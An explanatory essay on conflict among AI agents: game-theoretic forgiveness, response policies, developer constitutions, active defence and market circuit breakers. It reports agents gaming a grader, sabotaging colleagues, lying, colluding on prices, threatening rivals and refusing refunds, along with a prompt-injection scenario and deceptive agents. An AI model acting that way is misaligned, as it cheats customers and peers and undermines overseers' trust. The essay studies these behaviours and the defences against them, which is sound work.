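Readers soon pointed out that Newport's account of swarms didn't fit this incident, because the agents had separate tasks and had found each other without a manager. He accepted most of this in a correction on 1 September. He also noted that OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate, so the messages may not have been so surprising.

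Another reader asked what was wrong with saying that the agents had beliefs and goals, if that helps predict what they do. For example, the agents spent days trying to fool a grader that didn't exist, which is hard to explain without saying they believed it did. Newport's description of the loop is accurate, but it wouldn't have led OpenAI to expect this behavior.

Even so, "civilization" is the wrong word for what happened. The agents had a rough division of labour and a few rules, but they showed no sign of sharing a goal beyond passing their tests, and no agent could have made a promise that bound the rest. Goldstein's model of bargaining needs a party that can make such a promise. Agents that could attack together without being able to agree to stop would be dangerous in a different way, because there would be nobody to negotiate with.

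### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein's remedies follow from his three causes of war. To reduce disagreement about the odds of winning, he wants better tests of what AI systems can do, more research into how they work, and war games that include them. These will help only if both sides believe the results. A test whose results only people see, or one in which a model deliberately does badly, could make people more confident and a deal less likely.

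He would also design AI systems to analyse information as humans do, so that both sides reach similar estimates. But governments are already run by humans, and they have often gone to war with both sides expecting to win.

To counter shifts in power, Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI systems improve and stopping them from improving other AI systems. If this worked, it would remove the reason for a preventive war. But the limit would be hard to enforce, because any company or country that broke it would gain an advantage over those that kept to it. By his own reasoning, the AI systems might also object, because the limit is itself a bargain about power.

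To supply the missing focal points, he suggests making AI systems more like us. Some would be clearly military and others clearly civilian, and some might have bodies. People could publish a "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, showing which cluster of computers they would destroy if a given human city were destroyed. People could also give AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that a war might be limited to a fight over its borders. One objection is that a homeland would also give AI systems a base and a common cause, which they now lack.

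Other proposals would make it harder for AI systems to unite. Developers could build them in very different ways, so that they have trouble coordinating, or give each one a strong attachment to a human country. Goldstein borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who faces a mob of twenty. The mob could overpower him but won't if its members can't act together. But a divided opponent is also harder to make peace with, and AI systems loyal to rival countries might be drawn into those countries' wars.

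He also proposes that strong states promise to intervene if AI systems rebel in a weak one. That might deter a rebellion, but it could also turn a local fight into an international one, with the intervening states on different sides.

Trade could make war less likely, because AI systems that could own property and make contracts would have something to lose. But trading partners do fight. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were important customers of each other. An AI system that can own property can also save up for a conflict, so trade might speed up the shift in power that Goldstein fears.

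His last proposal is to bring AI systems into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own, because democracies have almost never fought each other. Political scientists disagree about why, and about whether this would hold for new democracies. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder have argued that countries becoming democratic are unusually prone to war. AI citizens might also be able to copy themselves, and without a rule for deciding which copies count, one that made a thousand copies before polling day would have a thousand votes.

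## Rules for how an agent should respond to an attack

The timber merchant has to write its sales agent's instructions before it knows who will cause trouble or why. A *response policy* is a rule fixed in advance for what an agent does when someone attacks, deceives or obstructs it. The policy has to be mild enough that accidents don't turn into feuds, but harsh enough that people don't take advantage of it. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied a simple version of this problem, which is how to treat a partner who has just cheated you but may not have meant to.

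### How one mistake starts a feud

In a *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, the same two players face each other in every round, instead of meeting at random as in Fearon and Laitin's model. Game theorists call cheating *defecting*. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

The best-known strategy is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, but in those tournaments no move went wrong by accident.

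Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by mistake in round 2.

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

Every defection after the first is a reprisal for the one before, so the feud has no natural end. Both players now average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

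Another mistake may end the feud, or it may leave both players defecting. Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that in the long run any amount of error reduces two tit-for-tat players' average score to what they would earn by choosing at random, which is 2.25 points a round with these payoffs. Making mistakes rarer doesn't raise that long-run average, because the mistakes that would end a feud also become rarer.

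Permanent retaliation is worse still. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) describes a strategy that never cooperated again after a single defection. It came 52nd out of 62 in the second tournament, and last among the 39 entries that never defected first. In theory it is the strongest deterrent, because it threatens the heaviest punishment for the smallest offence. But the other players didn't know about the threat until they had triggered it. A merchant could publish its rule in advance, but customers would still trigger it by mistake.

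### How much to forgive

*Generous tit-for-tat* always returns cooperation and forgives a randomly chosen share *q* of defections. If *q* is too large, the other player can gain more by defecting than by cooperating.

Take a partner who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. He gains 5 − 3 = 2 points from the defection. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the partner then gets 0 instead of 3. Cheating once doesn't pay as long as

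2 ≤ 3(1 − q)

which means that *q* can be at most 1/3. A partner who defects every time gets 5 when the other player forgives him and 1 when he doesn't, which averages 1 + 4*q*. That is no better than the 3 points he could get honestly as long as *q* is at most 1/2. The limit of 1/3 is the stricter one, so a player can forgive one defection in three without making it profitable to cheat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a general formula for this limit but says that these payoffs yield 25 per cent. That is a slip, since the formula gives one third.

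Feuds end quickly when both sides forgive a third of defections. A mistake has a 2/3 chance of provoking a reprisal, which has a 2/3 chance of provoking another, and so on. The average number of reprisals is therefore 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2, or (1 − *q*)/*q* if each side forgives with probability *q*.

| Share of defections forgiven | Average reprisals after one mistake | Points a round for a partner who always defects | Points a round for a partner who defects every other time |
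|---|---|---|---|
| None | No end | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.4 | 2.65 |
| 33% | 2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

*An honest partner gets 3 points a round. The last two columns assume that nobody makes mistakes.*

An agent that always forgives lets a cheat take 5 points every round, as the bottom row shows. Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable, because a cheat who knew which defections would go unpunished would commit only those.

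Generous players score much higher. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, two players who each forgive a third of defections average about 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players. If one move in ten goes wrong, the forgiving players still average about 2.74.

Simulations support forgiving about one third of defections, at least when everyone deals with everyone else. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found this in 1992, and Grim repeated their work with 121 strategies over 12,000 generations, letting the more successful ones multiply. Players close to strict tit-for-tat drove out the cheats, then gave way to players that forgave 10, 20 and finally 30 per cent of defections. But when Grim put the players on a grid where they dealt only with their neighbours, the best rate seemed to be about two thirds. The right amount of forgiveness depends on who deals with whom, as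 well as on the payoffs.

The best rule also depends on how common mistakes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if moves are nearly random, a player does best by always defecting. It also describes a tournament in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. Tit-for-tat came sixth out of 21. The strategies that beat it included one that retaliated only after two defections in a row, and two versions of a program that estimated how its partner responded to its own moves. A sales agent with good records could make similar estimates, and would then have less need to forgive at random.

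### Accepting a deserved reprisal

A player who has defected by mistake can also end the feud by accepting one reprisal without retaliating, which game theorists call *contrition*. In the example, A would cooperate in round 4, and so would B, because A had cooperated in round 3. Each player loses one point in total because of the mistake. A contrite player still punishes unprovoked defections, so cheats gain nothing from its restraint.

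According to *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to mistakes, and contrition works even better against those who have. But a player can be contrite only if it knows it was at fault. The furniture maker doesn't know that its agent has been cancelling orders, so it will see any retaliation as an unprovoked attack. So if the merchant's agent refuses an order, it should list the cancellations it is reacting to and send the list to a person.

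An apology could help too, but software can write a thousand of them with almost no effort. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* models apologies that require the offender to give something up, and finds that forgiveness can survive if the apologies are sincere. An apology from the furniture maker would be more convincing if it came with payment for the wasted lorries.

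### How language models play

In early tests, language models were far from generous. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. After the defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even when the researchers told it beforehand that the program would defect only once. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating in round 3.

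GPT-4 is now an old model, and it is not irrational to keep defecting in a game with a known last round. The second result is still useful because one sentence about mistakes changed the model's response. An operator could put that sentence in an agent's instructions today, but a hijacker could also send it in a message to get the agent to overlook what he is doing.

Later studies found large differences between models. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash retaliated and exploited partners who were too trusting, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini tended to forgive. When each game had a 10 per cent chance of ending after any round, GPT-4o mini did slightly better. When the chance was 75 per cent, it kept cooperating and soon died out, while Gemini grew from 2 of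 the 24 players to 16. The benefit of forgiving comes from future dealings, so a merchant has more reason to forgive a regular customer than a passing stranger.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured how often each of 25 models cooperated after its opponent had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
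|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

None of these models forgave as many as a third of defections. Affonso thinks that rates of 4 to 9 per cent, typical of Anthropic's models, are enough to stop one offence from locking both players into mutual defection. That seems optimistic, because if two players each forgave 4.5 per cent of defections, one mistake would lead to about 21 reprisals on average, and most of these games lasted ten rounds. But the figures probably understate how forgiving the models would be after a single lapse, because they include games against opponents that always defect, where forgiving makes no sense.

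The differences between versions may matter more to an operator. In the study's prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6 per cent. A merchant that upgraded its agent from the first to the second could end up with a much harsher response policy without changing the agent's instructions.

An operator might also ask a model to write the policy. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the game, then let the strategies compete in simulated populations. Cooperative strategies usually did well when no moves went wrong. But when 10 per cent of moves went wrong, aggressive strategies took over more often for every model and every style of prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6's strategies and the simplest prompt,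 the aggressive strategies' share of the outcomes rose from 2 to 24 per cent. Operators should therefore test a policy with errors as well, even if it looks peaceful without them.

Letting agents explain themselves helps them return to cooperation after a conflict. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, gave copies of Gemma 3, a fairly small Google model, a 10 per cent chance of making the wrong move. In one game without messages, two agents kept retaliating out of step, and by round 20 each had given up on cooperating with the other. In a game with messages, an agent wrote that it was defecting this round but hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both returned to cooperation. Across the study, when both agents had defected, messages raised the chance that an ordinary agent would cooperate again from 9 to 22 per cent.

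Deceivers used the same messages to keep their victims patient. Agents instructed to mislead broke more than four fifths of their promises to cooperate. They did badly in games with two players, where the victim could stop cooperating. They did much better when four players shared a resource, because no player could shut out the cheat alone. A single deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 7.13 points a round when agents could send messages and 3.76 when they couldn't. An explanation should therefore make an agent more willing to check what happened, but shouldn't be enough to restore a customer's access.

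### Choosing a reply when the agent may be wrong

Besides cooperating or defecting, a sales agent can refuse an order without harming the customer, or ask a person for help. The game also leaves out the possibility that a hijacker, rather than the customer, controls the purchasing agent. His cancellations would be deliberate and wouldn't stop by themselves, so forgiving a third of them would let him do more damage.

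The table compares six possible replies to the cancelled orders.

| Reply | What the sales agent does | Cost if it has misread the situation | Cost if the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | Reserves timber as usual | None | The losses continue |
| Refuse | Declines the suspicious order and explains why | One lost or delayed sale | The attacker can try a different order |
| Withdraw | Stops taking orders from anyone for now | All customers have to wait | The attacker has shut down the merchant's sales |
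| Report | Asks a person to phone the furniture maker | Some staff time | The losses continue until somebody acts |
| Block | Shuts out the furniture maker's account | A good customer can't order | The attacker may return under another name |
| Strike back | Keeps timber already paid for, or attacks the customer's computers | An innocent firm suffers and may retaliate | The real attacker may lose nothing |

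How sure the agent needs to be of an attack depends on the response it is considering. Suppose declining new orders would save the merchant £2,000 if the furniture maker is sabotaging the merchant, but cost £200 in lost trade if there is an innocent explanation. Declining is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is above 200/2,200, or about 9 per cent. Now suppose keeping the paid-for timber would recover £5,000 if the furniture maker is guilty, but cost £20,000 in damages and lost business if it is innocent. The agent would need to be more than 80 per cent sure of sabotage before keeping the timber.

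Declining also works if someone has hijacked the furniture maker's agent, because it stops the bad orders no matter who is sending them. Keeping the timber would punish the furniture maker, who is also a victim of the hijacker. An agent can refuse or block once it recognises harmful behaviour, but to strike back it also needs to know who is responsible, which is usually much harder to find out.

Reporting to a person works well with refusal, since the agent can decline the order while it waits for an answer. But people can miss or misunderstand reports, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent reported every odd order, staff would soon start ignoring its reports. The weakness of withdrawal is that anyone who can make the agent suspicious can stop it from working. This happened on a small scale in the study by Shapira and colleagues, where an agent disabled its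 own email.

A sensible policy for the merchant would be to decline suspicious new orders, keep delivering what customers have paid for, and have a person contact the customer. The agent could then resume normal trade once that person is satisfied. The policy also needs a record of past dealings, because neither tit-for-tat nor forgiveness has much effect between partners who don't remember each other. Anthropic observes that agents now enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them.

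### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should behave. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that its normal chain of authority has broken down, for example because someone has stolen the model. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage anything, copy itself elsewhere or resist a shutdown.

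Claude should stop, rather than resist, when it has evidence that it has been stolen, because the evidence could be fake. If Claude's rule were to resist anyone who had stolen it, an attacker could turn it against its rightful operator by convincing it that a theft had taken place. If the rule is to stop, the most the attacker can achieve with the same lie is to make Claude stop. That can still be serious if the agent is guarding something, since whatever it was guarding would be left unprotected.

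OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent of Anthropic's constitution, gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attached files or the output of tools. The constitution likewise tells Claude to treat instructions in a shared email or document as information. If the delivery calendar contains an order to reserve 400 beams, the purchasing agent should note the order but not obey it. The attack on the furniture maker would fail against an agent that always followed this rule, but prompt injection still works because models don't always follow it.

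Claude's constitution has a rule a little like tit-for-tat for AI agents that Claude does not work for. Claude need not follow their instructions, but it should be courteous to them if they are courteous too. If they turn out to be hostile, it may become suspicious of them, which is much milder than a reprisal.

Anthropic has also given some models a way to withdraw. In August 2025 it let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its chat app when a user was persistently abusive and attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. Claude was not to do this if someone might be about to harm themselves or others. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution, in case models have some form of welfare. Ending a chat by mistake does little harm, since the user can start a new one immediately. An agent in the middle of a delivery can't leave as easily, because someone would have to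 take over the unfinished job.

These documents describe what the companies want, but their models don't always comply. In Anthropic's contest between agents with incompatible orders, all the models it tested sabotaged their colleagues, although many later made peace. One Mythos Preview agent was right to weigh its options carefully, but it did so only once it was already in the fight. It noted that it could lock the others out, called this "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and compared it with an endless fight that would leave the shared system unusable.

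### Active defence

*Active defence* means acting against the attacker's own systems as well as blocking the attack. A company might, for instance, break into the attacking server to delete stolen files or switch it off. Setting traps on its own network is much less controversial because the company owns the machines.

The law generally forbids private counterattacks. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorisation, with no exception for victims. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar. A bill introduced in Congress in 2017 would have let American companies enter an attacker's system for limited purposes, such as identifying the attacker, if they notified the FBI first. Congress did not pass it.

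Supporters of active defence reasonably complain that the police are often slow, that many attackers are abroad, and that the victim may be the only one who can see the attack while it is happening. AI makes these problems worse because an intrusion can spread within hours, as the one at Hugging Face did. A victim who could reach the attackers' computers might delete stolen passwords before anyone could use them.

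The victim of an attack often doesn't know whose computers it came from. Hugging Face didn't know, and it expelled OpenAI's agents without touching anyone else's machines. If American defences had struck back automatically during the Solar Sunrise intrusions of 1998, they might have damaged an internet provider in the Emirates that the traffic passed through, and the teenagers in California behind the intrusions would have been unharmed.

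A court can check the evidence first, although judges also make mistakes. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded an American court to give it control of web domains belonging to the company No-IP, because criminals were using some of them to run malicious software. Many of No-IP's law-abiding customers lost their service, and Microsoft returned the domains within days. An agent that acted without a court would be even less likely to discover such a problem beforehand, and could repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone complained.

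Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warn that agents might start using active defence without anyone deciding that they should. In their example, two states use AI agents for both attack and defence. The attacking agents learn that more aggressive attacks get them further into a network, and the defending agents learn that active defence protects a network better than passive defence. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, the two sides could spiral into cyberattacks with consequences in the real world.

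The example is hypothetical, and the essay offers no experiment in which a defensive agent learned to strike back, but the mechanism is plausible. If training rewards an agent only for keeping its own network safe, disabling a stranger's server counts as a success whenever it stops an attack, and the stranger's losses don't count. This is Jervis's security dilemma again, except that the agent may never have had a reason to consider the other side. Developers could penalize the agent in training for those losses, and operators could withhold the tools it would need to act outside its own network.

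The SIPRI researchers also want neutral test sites where agents from different companies can interact before anyone deploys them, and shared norms for how agents treat each other, which they call a "social contract". The test sites seem more urgent, because a company that tests a defensive agent only against its own models will not find out how the agent behaves when another company's agent misunderstands it.

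### The side effects of training agents to resist

People could easily exploit passive agents, although passivity would be the simplest rule. GPT-4o mini died out because it kept cooperating with players who cheated it. If a sales agent gives a refund to anyone who sounds upset, people will soon pretend to be upset to get refunds. Developers therefore have good reason to train models to resist manipulation.

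Training an agent to resist attacks can make it treat others badly. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced training meant to help Claude resist adversarial agents, Claude began to behave badly in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending-machine businesses. It often lied, formed illegal cartels with its competitors, threatened them and refused to give customers refunds. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training. The behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Claude Opus 4.8's training.

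The company removed both, so this doesn't show how much each contributed. Training a model to make money is an obvious reason for it to withhold refunds, but the cartels may not have needed special training. In a separate pricing experiment, Anthropic told several agents to maximise their own profits and gave them a private channel, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct way of communicating, the agents used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

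The refunds are still worrying because the people asking for them were customers. One possible explanation is that training against many hostile agents gives a model too high a prior probability that anyone it deals with is hostile, so an ordinary complaint looks like attempted fraud. A sales agent with this bias would be more likely to interpret the cancelled orders as sabotage and to respond with threats.

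Anderson is also concerned that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold on to their current goal more tightly and become harder for people to correct. This would conflict with the constitution, under which Claude should accept a shutdown even when it believes the wrong people are in charge. An agent may struggle to tell from a conversation whether an instruction to stop comes from its operator or a manipulator.

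In Anthropic's tests, some of its models believed a liar for too long, and in other tests groups of agents ignored the one member who had the decisive fact. Anthropic points out that making agents more suspicious of everyone would help with the first problem but worsen the second. People handle this by trusting some sources more than others and by considering what a speaker has to gain.

Researchers could find out what caused Claude's behaviour by training one copy only to resist adversarial agents and another only to run a business, then giving both a mixture of honest customers and cheats. Ideally, a copy would refuse the cheats and still pay honest customers their refunds. In the meantime, an operator can limit the damage by restricting the agent's access, so that the merchant's agent, for example, can't hold back timber that a customer has paid for, however suspicious its training has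 made it.

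## Devices that halt a chain of actions

Even a sensible response policy can fail if the agent does not follow it or if two agents with sensible policies keep provoking each other. A *circuit breaker* is a device or rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a set limit, so that people can assess what is happening. It is named after the switch in a household fuse box that cuts the power when too much current flows, whatever caused the surge. A circuit breaker on the merchant's sales agent could likewise stop the bogus orders before anyone knew who was behind them.

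The designer of a circuit breaker must choose what it measures, what limit triggers it, what it stops, and who may restart activity and on what evidence. Stock exchanges have been making these choices since 1988, and several crashes have tested them.

### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 per cent. Some of the selling came from *portfolio insurance*, in which large investors used computer models to sell stock-index futures as prices fell. (Futures are contracts to trade at a later date for a price fixed now.) Each round of selling pushed prices down, which led to more selling under the models.

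The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), led by the banker Nicholas Brady, investigated the 1987 crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation*, one theme of its report was that investors' difficulty in reaching the market made the fall worse. Uncoordinated trading halts, overloaded systems and unanswered telephones all kept them out. The task force wanted planned halts instead of what it called "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

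American exchanges introduced the first planned trading halts in 1988. At first, a fall of 250 points in the Dow (about 12 per cent) stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points (about 19 per cent) stopped it for two. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from large trading firms, traces the history of these rules.

A limit set in points becomes tighter as the market rises. By 27 October 1997, the exchanges had raised the first limit to a fall of 350 points in the Dow, but that was now only 4.54 per cent. The Dow reached this limit for the first time that day, and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points and reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day. Many people thought afterwards that the second limit had been too close to the first and may have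 added to the selling. The exchanges then replaced the point limits with higher ones of 10, 20 and 30 per cent.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 investors were worried about European government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5 per cent. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the regulators' report on what happened next, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length.

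- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- **2:41 to 2:44.** High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, had bought some of these contracts and now began to sell them on. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. The price fell about 3 per cent.
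- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price fell another 1.7 per cent. Standing orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.
- **2:45:28.** The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.
- **2:45:33.** Trading resumed. The price steadied and then began to recover.
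- **By 3:00.** Many individual shares had fallen further. In 20 minutes, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 level, some for a penny and some for $100,000.
- **By 3:08.** Most prices had returned to reasonable levels.

The fund's program sold more when volume rose, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more. For example, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then passed those contracts around until the volume reached 20,000, the program would sell 1,800, although no new buyer had appeared.

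The crash could happen without any program malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together, the short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

During the five-second pause, people and programs could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. An auction then set a new price. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), the pause came exactly when the E-mini reached its low for the day. The pause seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return. It did not stop the fund's program, which kept selling until 2:51. Some buyers might have returned anyway because prices were so low, and one case isn't enough to tell how many.

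Other halts that afternoon did less good. The market-wide breaker never tripped, because the Dow fell about 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent limit. The New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, at 2:46:10, but orders went to other exchanges. On one of them, 104 seconds later, the shares traded for a cent. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, points to this lack of coordination. The times support its case, though it had an interest in directing attention away from its own market.

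Many trading firms also had their own automatic pauses. Each firm had good reason to stop trading when prices looked wrong, but together these pauses removed many of the remaining buyers. The effect on the furniture maker would be much the same if a dozen merchants' agents each dropped him as a precaution.

### The present American limits

The exchanges adopted lower limits in 2012, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close.

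| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Trading stops for the day | Trading stops for the day |

*The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.*

A computer checks the index every second. After a 15-minute halt, trading resumes with an auction for each share on its main exchange, and nobody has to show first that the cause of the fall has gone away.

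Individual shares have their own limits, which regulators introduced after the flash crash. On 24 August 2015 these limits triggered 1,278 halts, although the S&P 500 fell less than 6 per cent and the market-wide breaker didn't trip. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many shares but trade like a single one. Nearly half of the shares in such funds had not started trading when the New York exchange opened, so it was hard to tell what the funds were worth. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund tracking Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, and those shares had opened on time.

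The market-wide breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

*Falls are from the previous day's close. The market opens at 9:30 a.m.*

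Each time, trading stopped in more than 9,000 shares and funds. But the Chicago exchange didn't receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard about each halt in a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Over the four days, traders exchanged about 4,400 more contracts during these delays.

### Whether halts calm trading

A breaker might speed up the fall it is meant to stop. If investors expect trading to halt soon, those who want to sell have a reason to do so at once, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

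*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices swung much more as they neared the level that triggers a halt, which made a halt more likely. The paper reports that real market data support the model's predictions. According to MIT Sloan, where Chen teaches, the breaker also generally lowered prices in the model.

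China had the worst experience with circuit breakers. Its rules, which took effect in January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rules that night. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect, in which shares nearing their own upper price limits were pulled towards them. By one measure, this pull was six times as strong when the index was within 3 per cent of the market-wide limit, but only a few shares reached their upper limits during the crash.

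The American evidence is more favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices were more volatile just after the March 2020 halts, but investors traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect.

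The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, partly because the index kept falling after trading resumed, which suggested to the group that it had not been drawn to 7 per cent in particular. This is weak evidence because the theory concerns what happens before a halt. March 2020 may also be a poor test, since three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, which left little time for a rush to sell to build up.

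Under both China's 2016 limits and the American limits of 1997, the second limit was close to the first and reaching it closed the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. The present American limits leave a wide gap between the price fall that triggers a short halt and the one that triggers a long halt, which may explain much of the difference. Another possible remedy is to base halts on how much prices are swinging rather than how far they have fallen, which causes less of a rush in the theoretical paper *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

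South Korea halts stock trading when the market falls by 8, 15 or 20 per cent. The first halt applies only if the fall lasts for more than a minute, which filters out brief errors. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) also describes a milder measure, the "sidecar", which temporarily restricts only trading by computer programs. Even so, on 6 November 2026 the exchange had to halt trading for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). A halt gives people time to think, but they may still want to sell afterwards.

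### Circuit breakers in software

Programmers also use the name "circuit breaker" for a common way to stop one failing program from bringing down others. Michael Nygard popularised it in his book *Release It!* (2007). When an overloaded program is slow to answer, the programs that depend on it tend to repeat their requests, which adds to the load. A circuit breaker between them counts failed requests and blocks new ones when too many have failed.

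A software circuit breaker has three states, named after electrical circuits. It lets requests through when *closed* and blocks them when *open*. After a set time, an open breaker becomes *half-open* and lets a few requests through as a test. It closes if they succeed and opens again if they fail.

Suppose the furniture maker usually reserves about 40 beams a day, and the merchant sets a limit of 100 in any 24 hours. The hijacked purchasing agent starts reserving 30 beams every ten minutes.

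| Time | State | What the merchant's system does |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Closed | Accepts 30 beams |
| 9:10 | Closed | Accepts 30 more, making 60 |
| 9:20 | Closed | Accepts 30 more, making 90 |
| 9:30 | Open | Declines an order that would make 120, declines all later ones and alerts staff |
| 10:30 | Half-open | Accepts one order of up to five beams as a test |

Without the breaker, the yard would be holding 570 beams by noon. With it, the yard holds at most 95.

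How quickly a breaker opens depends on what it counts. The hijacker cancels his orders only a few hours before dispatch, so a breaker that counts cancellations might not open for days. One that counts reserved beams opens within half an hour, but it will also stop a furniture maker who reserves many beams after winning a large contract.

The half-open state is less useful against an attack. A successful test is good evidence that an overloaded server has recovered, but a single normal order doesn't show that the hijacker has gone. After a suspected attack, it would be better for a person to close the breaker once the furniture maker has confirmed by phone that it has checked its agent and replaced its keys.

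### A circuit breaker inside the model

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, a 2024 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, uses the term "circuit breakers" for a way of training language models. When a model produces something harmful, its internal activity follows recognisable patterns. The researchers trained models to move away from those patterns while keeping their usual activity on harmless requests. A model trained this way may start a harmful answer and then break off into gibberish.

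In the researchers' own tests, attacks succeeded much less often and agents took fewer harmful actions. Other researchers later found that the protection was weaker than those results suggested, and that determined attackers could still get harmful output much of the time.

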